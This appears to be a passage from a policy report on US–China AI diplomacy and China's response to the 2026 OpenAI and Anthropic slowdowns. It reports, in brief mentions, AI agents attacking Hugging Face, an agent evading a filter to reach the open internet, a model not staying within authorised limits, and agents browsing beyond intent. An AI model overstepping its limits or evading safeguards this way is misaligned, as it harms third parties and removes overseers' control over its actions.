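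In 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched a newer channel, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net). The launch took place at a conference of a Belt and Road science alliance that the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped found. Their joint statement, AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), asks researchers to turn their findings into policy proposals and to report ethical risks promptly, but it contains no red lines, tests or limits on development.

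AIR Net looks well connected in China. Its expert members include the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement on deceptive models, and Xue Lan is on its advisory board. Twenty of the thirty expert members work in mainland China and one works for an American think tank. The rest come from places such as Germany, Brazil, Russia and Turkey. The network, whose main British link is Cambridge, may help Zeng carry foreign ideas into Chinese policy discussions, but it is poorly placed to reach policymakers in Washington.

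### Geneva and Lima

The first US–China government talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them when they met near San Francisco the previous November, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two delegations had different priorities, and the talks stalled. A second round was due, but after Trump returned to office in January 2025 neither government put it on the agenda.

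The unofficial meetings and the US–China agreement to hold government talks are linked only by subject and timing, and no official appears to have said that one led to the other. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks about a month after the first IDAIS meeting and the second private meeting of company staff, and two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Bletchley was an official event with a Chinese delegation, and the US government had its own reasons to raise AI.

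In November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is more plausible that unofficial talks contributed to this agreement, since the Brookings–Tsinghua group had been discussing military AI for five years, but the main push was official. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. The scientists and former officials may still have helped make the idea familiar in Beijing, much as Pugwash did with missile defence.

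The Lima understanding is the most specific agreement the two governments have reached on AI. Neither had to give up much, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding led to little else for a year and a half, as AFP observed in The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

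Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two governments sometimes described the results differently.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors |
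| Washington, 23–25 September | An AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November; a communication channel for AI incidents | The same, with "super intelligence" in place of AI, and the next exchange "by November" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI |

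These accounts and the public information about Geneva and Lima include no commitment by either government to slow AI development. They also do not mention limits on training, thresholds for dangerous abilities or ways to check what a developer is doing. If American companies paused AI development, China would not break any known agreement by continuing.

AI was a side issue in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef exports and rare earths. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the planned AI dialogue two days later, in a short reply to a journalist. Bessent had already told CNBC that the Chinese were willing to talk because the United States was ahead.

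Bessent's concern with non-state actors closely matched the London statement of IDAIS, which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed less than a month earlier. This is the most suggestive link between the scientists and the officials, but both groups were probably reacting to the same thing. Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what hackers might do with it. The London participants had cited systems with such hacking abilities, and before the summit Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model". The Fudan researchers said the two countries' trade and economic teams had been working on AI ahead of the meeting, but did not mention any contribution from scientists.

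The trade negotiators continued to handle AI. On 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit to Washington began, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for twelve hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent said afterwards that they had formalised a series of AI dialogues and would open an "incident line", according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on a list of the worst dangers, and named uncontrollable agents, cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors.

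Bessent's list resembled the Shanghai and London statements of IDAIS, but he had a more recent reason to worry about uncontrollable agents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and he raised the attack himself when he discussed the talks with CNBC. He said the laboratories were responsible for their agents and could "slow down anytime they want to". He thus treated slowing down as a decision for the companies, not a subject for the talks with China.

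Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the September results, which lists AI seventh of eight items. The American text is nearly identical, judging by the passages in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), except that it uses Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

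Around the time Xi arrived back in Beijing, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and said of technical exchange that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks, but it would be the most useful item on the agenda for anyone hoping for a coordinated slowdown, because the two sides would first need a common way to measure dangerous abilities.

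### Who runs the talks

The choice of negotiators matters as much as the wording. The delegation China sent to Geneva in 2024 had a foreign-affairs background. He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member who once ran the NDRC, the economic planning commission, could pass on a request to Chinese industry, which the 2024 delegation probably couldn't. None of the scientists in the unofficial dialogues has comparable power.

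But a trade negotiator is likely to bargain over AI safety alongside chips and tariffs. The Fudan researchers call chip sales the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Sun Chenghao of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua had recommended in May that the two sides discuss chips in separate meetings to protect the atmosphere. That separation is hard to keep because the same officials handle both subjects.

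People from the unofficial (Track II) dialogues follow the official (Track I) talks closely and comment on them in public, as Sun did with his advice. It is unknown whether anyone in He's office asked for that advice.

### An incident channel without an agreed incident

The incident channel is the most practical result of the September summit. Suppose an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power company's network during a test. The company would have to notice and tell Washington, and American officials would have to decide the event was serious enough to report. They would then contact a known person in Beijing and try to show that nobody had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this last step is the unclear one, according to AFP's report *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times.

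The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who will answer the line. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by AFP, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. Chinese experts who met in Hong Kong later in the year also wanted common definitions first. China has left US crisis calls unanswered before, most recently in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

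Companies may not want to report either. In October 2026 a group of private investigators said they had found a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of other firms' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal things that might hurt their reputation. Through an official channel, a government can share only what laboratories disclose or what it finds out itself.

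A working channel would still be useful in a slowdown. If an American company stopped training because a model had tried to escape, Washington could explain the danger to Beijing directly, and Chinese officials might take that explanation more seriously than a blog post by the company's chief executive. The September texts allow this but don't require it. Venice's signatories had gone further, asking for a domestic authority in each country to detect incidents and a global plan for responding to them.

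AFP reported that the two governments meant to settle the details at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese readout does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

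The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI should never be allowed to carry out major military actions on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's public remarks were broader and did not mention the armed forces. Military AI is the subject American and Chinese think tanks have discussed longest, so their talks may have contributed to the agreement, but because it is unwritten, nobody can compare its wording with their proposals.

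Bessent and He do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear in December, according to The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post. The two men may have met privately. The Korea Times had suggested that the promised November exchange might mean the leaders' meeting, in which case the governments kept to their schedule, though the exchange consisted of only a few sentences from each side. The trade talks moved faster. The Board of Trade, set up in May, held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture planned to meet for the first time soon afterwards.

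## China's response to the slowdowns of autumn 2026

While the two governments were arranging their talks, OpenAI and Anthropic held back parts of their work without first agreeing anything with Beijing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the rest of the industry to slow down too. The period from September to early December 2026 is therefore the closest so far to a direct test of how China responds to a Western slowdown. Chinese officials avoided taking a position on the slowdown. State newspapers attacked the Americans' motives, and in December two senior scientists said that China should not slow its own industry.

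### What slowed and what carried on

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

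On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter that should have kept it off the open internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with access to tools. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

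Anthropic took smaller steps at first. At the end of August it said it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The Associated Press reported that the delay would run from November to January, or longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

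| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October, with no new date |
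| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Companies kept releasing new models during this period. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two rounds of pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of the month. Weeks before the November announcement, the research group METR examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

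Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the American lead. This is a real sacrifice for one company, but Anthropic can use the six weeks for other research, and if METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models will still have improved much more in 2026 than in 2025.

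### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. "Left unchecked, it could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems," he wrote, as quoted in The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*. He proposed that Anthropic first act alone by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and governments would eventually cooperate worldwide.

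He said American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, because otherwise projects linked to the Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore asked Washington to ban sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted it to act against smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, theft of model weights and unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He thought these measures could greatly widen the American lead within three to five years, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

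Under this argument, if American models are nine months ahead, their developers can spend up to nine months on safety and still be level with China at the end. Tighter chip controls lengthen the lead and so allow more time for safety. The problem is that this gives a Chinese developer little reason to slow down. Holding back would put it further behind with no promise of anything in return, while continuing at full speed would narrow the gap and force the Americans to speed up again.

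Amodei proposed safety cooperation with China while the United States stayed ahead, and said that the United States and others should try to bring China under similar limits. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, though Gu points out that Altman and Musk publicly endorsed the slower pace but not the measures against China.

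In his longer essay of 30 November, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments for commercial models, tests by government agencies or testers they license, and evaluators inside each company. He also wanted the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The Free Press Journal counts five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own more capable successors with little human involvement). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also lists a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could deploy new capabilities, but it appeared on a small Pakistani technology site, and the Associated Press does not mention that proposal.

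The Associated Press account contains no new request for chip controls, but rivalry with China is still a theme. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In an essay published the same day, Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost" and asked for more coordination between the leading laboratories.

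Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record and begun trading on 19 November. The rise may have had other causes, but a Chinese sceptic could reasonably ask whether the announcement had hurt the company.

### What Chinese officials said

The foreign ministry responded first, on 14 September. At its daily briefing, a Reuters reporter asked for comment on the calls to slow down and on Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Xinhua printed the full two-sentence reply by the spokesman, Guo Jiakun. He said that AI concerns the welfare of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He added that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests.

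The reporter had asked about two subjects in one question, and Guo answered only the one about the Chinese threat, without mentioning slowing down. Bloomberg's reporter noticed and asked him the next day to explain his view of the call to slow down and China's assessment of the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. The Chinese news site Guancha published his longer second answer in full.

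This time Guo said that China had noted the remarks by people in the American AI industry. He said that the faster the technology advanced, the more accurately people had to set its direction, the more precisely they had to judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they had to improve measures against loss of control. He cited the new edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. He ended by saying that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution on their own, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

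Guo still gave no opinion on slowing down, and said nothing specific about biological weapons. Amodei wants developers to slow down until safety work catches up, whereas Guo took the pace of development for granted and wanted governance to keep up with it, which is also how Chinese officials had described their own policy since at least 2025. Guo's last point may be an objection to any slowdown that American companies organise among themselves, or it may leave room for one that governments negotiate.

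Chinese leaders probably had no settled position, and with Xi Jinping due in Washington the following week, a spokesman had good reason not to improvise one. On 28 September, after the summit, Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the new government dialogue on AI, according to China Review News, a Hong Kong agency. He again gave priority to the United Nations.

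Later accounts made Guo's replies sound firmer than they were. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Global Times, a nationalist Party-owned newspaper, quoted his first reply as an answer to the "slow down" narrative. Faisal wrote that the ministry had dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy. Guo did accuse people of spreading threat narratives, but the charge about supremacy came from newspapers.

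China's commerce ministry probably did not comment on the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, cited a Global Times article in reporting that the ministry had called the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony". But in ChinaTechNews' summary of Global Times coverage of the essay, *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), the ministry's remarks are about distillation.

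On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Gu counts six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. China's Ministry of Commerce responded three days before the essay appeared. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it said that the charge had no basis in fact or law and that companies everywhere distil models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to pressure Chinese firms, but also offered constructive talks on AI.

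The mistake is understandable, because the two events were four days apart and Amodei's essay also asked for action against distillation. Chinese officials must have read the essay the same way, as the latest in a series of American moves against Chinese AI companies.

### What the state newspapers said

The Global Times was much harsher than the foreign ministry. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" directed at China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. It also used the danger that worries Amodei as an argument against his plan, saying that excluding China from AI innovation would increase "risks of loss of control".

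The newspaper then published a report in which Chinese experts called Amodei's proposals "hostile" and "groundless". The website of People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, reprinted it on 14 September as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation yet wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, a company seems like "strategic infrastructure" and becomes more valuable to investors.

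Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who argued in 2025 for US–China cooperation on existential risks, also took part. According to Stan, she noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Three more Global Times articles followed that week. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) cited the safety incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed as signs that advanced systems were starting to act beyond the limits their developers intended. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that Washington's worry about China was pushing safety aside. Two days later, Qi argued that both the people who wanted to slow down and the officials who rejected a moratorium wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi: "No company will actually slow down."

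The longest article, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), compared what the companies said with what they did. It listed Anthropic's computing contracts, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. It also noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after the company's plans to list on the stock market became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought that talk of a slowdown could make any weakness in revenue look like responsibility.

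The criticism about motives comes largely from Americans, such as the former White House official David Sacks, whom the reporters quote, and it does not show that the danger is imaginary. The criticism about conduct was fair to Anthropic in mid-September but incomplete on OpenAI, because the reporters cited the launch of GPT-6 Astra and omitted the pauses in August. It became weaker still in November, when Anthropic delayed its pretraining after the flotation had already raised the money.

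The complaint about exclusion is the strongest. A China Daily editorial compared the American proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The editorial also called for the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone. Chinese officials have little reason to agree to a plan that calls for limits on China while promising to widen America's lead over it.

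Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre made the point more carefully in Lianhe Zaobao. He thought that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but that they would turn into competition policy if people judged them by how much they delayed Chinese AI. He wanted safety cooperation to begin with limited risks that both sides feared and could verify.

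None of the analysts Qi and Chen quote said that China should use an American pause to pull ahead, though state journalists would be unlikely to print such a plan. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi that September, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the group's members. His government was still promoting Chinese models abroad, which is in tension with the delays for open-weight releases that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed up to in London.

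### The Hong Kong forum

The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum met at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published their November essays. Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore co-hosted it. Accounts of the panel on slowing down come from a South China Morning Post report of 3 December, and the fullest is in The Free Press Journal.

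Gao Wen of the Peng Cheng Laboratory, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy rather than restrain AI over various concerns. But he made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or change their own goals without human involvement.

Gong Ke, who runs an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, and objected to powerful people with vested interests setting it. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety rules. He wanted developers to have a legal duty to report incidents.

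Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the panel and was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he too did not ask for slower development. The other panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

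Of the three, only Xue had signed IDAIS statements, those of Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. None of the IDAIS statements had asked for a general slowdown, so his silence about one was consistent with what he had signed. In Hong Kong, Gao and Gong rejected the slowdown, but neither appears to have signed any IDAIS statement, so they were not breaking a commitment.

Gao's remarks are better evidence of official thinking than anything in the Global Times, because he lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and still advises the state. He also seems to take the danger seriously, since he co-wrote the 2021 paper with Huang Tiejun that discussed machines people can't control. He has apparently believed for years both that general AI could become dangerous and that China should develop it quickly.

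| Question | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Hong Kong panel, December 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI development slow in general? | Not proposed | Gao and Gong: no | Yes, without stopping |
| What about systems that improve themselves? | Forbidden without explicit human approval and help | Gao: restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals | A speed limit |
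| Who decides? | Governments, under common rules and international audits | Gong: evidence and market forces set the pace, within strict safety rules | Lawmakers, with tests by public agencies or licensed testers |

Gao's exception is close to the first Beijing red line, but the two don't cover exactly the same systems. An AI that built a stronger successor with exactly the same goals would cross the red line but might not fall under Gao's exception. Conversely, large language models often turn out to have abilities that nobody planned, so a strict reading of "design limits" would cover most frontier models, which Gao probably didn't intend. Regulators can't use his exception until it is defined, and the Beijing list had the same problem.

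Gong's incident reports go beyond the red lines, which do not mention reporting. They are closer to the Venice proposal for national authorities that detect and respond to incidents, and to the channel that Washington and Beijing had just announced. A duty to report would give Chinese regulators their first regular information about what goes wrong inside laboratories, but it would not slow any laboratory down.

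The comparison with aviation supports stricter rules than Gong may have intended. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can later ground a whole fleet. In March 2019 China's aviation regulator was the first to ground Boeing's 737 MAX, after a second crash. If AI were regulated the same way, the state could hold back a model until its maker had shown it was safe, which is most of what Amodei asked for in November. Gong also said that AI is an engineering system built by people, and so not an uncontrollable force of nature. But engineers can build things they don't fully understand, a complaint Zhang Bo made about neural networks in 2022.

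Xue's warning is the best objection to Gao's approach. If a company can't tell beforehand when its model will cross a limit, a rule that applies only to models that have already crossed it comes too late. Regulators would need tests during training and a margin of safety, and they would sometimes have to stop a model that turned out to be harmless. Such targeted limits would begin to slow development, at least for the most capable systems. The panel doesn't seem to have pursued the point.

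Chinese regulators may soon be able to put such limits in a comprehensive AI law. Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one, although state media had run articles against such a law in April. Gao's exception and Gong's reporting duty could plausibly be included in a draft, since neither would need a new theory of AI safety.

Xinhua also covered the forum, but its report does not mention the slowdown. It quotes the universities' leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on cooperation, education and the city's role as a bridge. Xinhua may simply report ceremonies this way, but the omission makes the refusal look less like a message Beijing wanted to broadcast.

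### What Chinese companies did

Chinese developers kept releasing models. DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September and cut its prices again. Around 22 September, Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models openly. TechNode reported that the company had scaled up reinforcement learning to build them, at about the time OpenAI was suspending some of its own reinforcement learning.

Demand for Chinese models was also strong. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, handled 115 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in the week to 6 September. Chinese models accounted for 56.72 trillion of these and had led American ones for nineteen weeks. Gu takes this as a sign that China was quietly winning the market while diplomats argued. But OpenRouter's customers choose cheap models for everyday work, so these figures reflect price more than the pace of frontier research.

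None of this shows that Chinese companies sped up in response. DeepSeek's release came two days before Amodei's first essay, and Xiaomi must have begun training long before the essay. A company that reacted in September by starting a bigger training run would probably have no results to release until the following year. The only response outsiders could have seen within weeks was a cancelled or delayed release, and no Chinese developer appears to have announced one because of the American pauses. Z.ai had already staged the release of GLM-5.3 by early September, so that wasn't a response to them.

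Chinese companies also lacked OpenAI's immediate reason to pause, which was that its own agents had escaped their limits. The unintended browsing that Tencent admitted to in October was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. It is unknown how a Chinese laboratory would respond to an accident as bad as OpenAI's.

Safety experts in Chinese industry also said little about speed. At a forum in Shanghai, reported on 9 November, academician He Jifeng wanted developers to build explainability and verification into AI from the start. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, told the Global Times that finding and repairing faults in finished products was becoming inadequate. He said some models could already carry out attacks on their own, and waiting for damage could mean heavy losses. If every laboratory followed his advice, development would probably slow somewhat,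 but he presented the advice as better engineering. His company presumably benefits when developers take safety more seriously.

Chan reported that Chinese companies thought runaway self-improvement was far off and were trying to go faster, but the Hong Kong panellists agreed that it was already a problem for the industry. If company engineers come to share the panellists' view, their behaviour might change, but there is no sign yet that it has.

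### Why the test is weak

Most Chinese observers had very little time to react to the most serious slowdown. Anthropic's delay began in November, but Amodei did not disclose it until November 30, and Gao and Gong spoke two days later. Even counting from the first essay, the whole period lasted less than twelve weeks, and governments rarely change industrial policy that quickly.

The slowdown was also too small for a Chinese planner to notice from the models being released. Two companies held back some of their work while releasing other models, and Google released one too. Amodei estimated that the United States would still be at least four months ahead after the delay. The slowdown did not give a Chinese laboratory trying to catch up enough of an opening to change its plans, and one that wanted to hold back could not have cited a general American halt.

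Beijing could not independently confirm the slowdowns. Outsiders cannot check whether a pretraining run has been delayed, since the chips can do other work in the meantime. METR did see inside Anthropic, but it found acceleration. Chinese officials had to take the word of an executive who was asking Washington to cut off China's supply of chips.

His request for chip controls is the hardest factor to separate from the result. The Trump administration tightened chip rules in mid-November, for its own reasons. When the Global Times attacked the essay, most of its quotations and complaints concerned the parts about China. The test can't show whether it would have attacked a slowdown without those parts just as fiercely.

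The American government did not support slowing down either. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because he feared losing the lead to China. Trump also claimed that only China was pleased by the campaign against AI and data centres. To Beijing, the slowdown looked like a private decision by two companies, which the American president opposed. No American official asked China to slow down too, so China did not have to refuse.

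Chinese laboratories that changed their training plans after Amodei's first essay should begin to show the results in early 2027. Anthropic intends to start pretraining its next model in January, unless Amodei extends the delay.

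## How much the signals should change a forecast

Until Chinese laboratories release the models they trained after Amodei's first essay, forecasters have mostly signatures, speeches and pledges to go on. Some specialists see these as signs of real willingness to cooperate, others see them as empty talk, and a few think they predict which dangers China will work on but not how fast it will develop AI.

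### Willingness to cooperate

MIRI opens its July 2026 memo by claiming that China has consistently signalled its willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The examples it lists run from that year's national AI plan to Xi's speech in Shanghai. They include the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which China backed talks under the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The list is persuasive because it is long and the speakers are senior. A government that was only being polite could have dropped the subject in 2025, when leading American officials turned sceptical of global AI governance.

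Singer of Carnegie argues that a policy idea needs recognisably Chinese roots to last in China, so Beijing tends to launch a domestic version shortly before it joins the international one. For example, it announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. He likewise read the December 2024 company pledge as a possible step towards the Seoul commitments.

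People who attended WAIC in 2026 reported similar impressions. Triolo heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Several people Graylin met told him, without being prompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

MIRI's list includes only things that people said or signed. Singer's forecast went further, so it could be tested, and it was mostly wrong, since only two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments.

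MIRI could fairly reply that nobody has yet offered China a deal to accept or refuse. Chinese officials have asked for common rules, so they can refuse to hold back alone without contradicting themselves. Graylin's contacts also said they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. This is a good defence of Chinese sincerity, but it makes the statements less useful here, because willingness to sign a treaty is poor evidence of what China would do if American companies slowed down without one.

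### Cheap talk

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks Western experts, including Singer, Matt Sheehan and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, have imagined a convergence. As evidence, he offers a small test in which he asked three Chinese companies' chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, but when asked about Taiwan, its model also said that no democratisation process existed there.

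Colville's test should change a forecast more than another quotation would, because it indicates which kind of safety the companies put into their products when a regulator can refuse to register them.

Sceptics also see a diplomatic motive. AI Frontiers describes CnAISDA as mainly China's voice in international discussions, and more a platform for engagement than a system of supervision. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy among its members. A reputation for responsibility helps China recruit members for such bodies. Graylin also sets out a sceptical case, which he doesn't fully share, about what Beijing wants in return. The request he heard most often was to remove Chinese firms from American sanctions lists, which sceptics argue would give China real capability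 in exchange for goodwill.

A government that censors chatbots can still fear losing control of them. China has already built a system for testing models before release, and a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would need much the same system. Colville wrote in the summer of 2025, a year before Xi spoke about loss of control, and Triolo sees a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking since then. Even AI Frontiers says CnAISDA could be the start of something important, and would treat a larger role for it inside China as evidence of real concern.

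Colville's side can answer that Chinese regulators were still concerned mainly with content in July 2026, as Graylin heard at WAIC. The evidence for a change of mind consists largely of speeches, which the sceptics already distrust. Cheap talk explains CnAISDA well, but it explains the domestic work on AI agents less well, since Chinese agencies did that work quickly and with little foreign attention.

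### Which risks, but not how fast

Graylin comes closest to the view that Chinese statements predict which risks China will focus on, but not how fast it will develop AI. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. This fits his judgement that talks about criminals and terrorists are more likely to succeed than talks about loss of control. AI Frontiers likewise concluded that China put development and growth ahead of frontier safety in both domestic and foreign policy.

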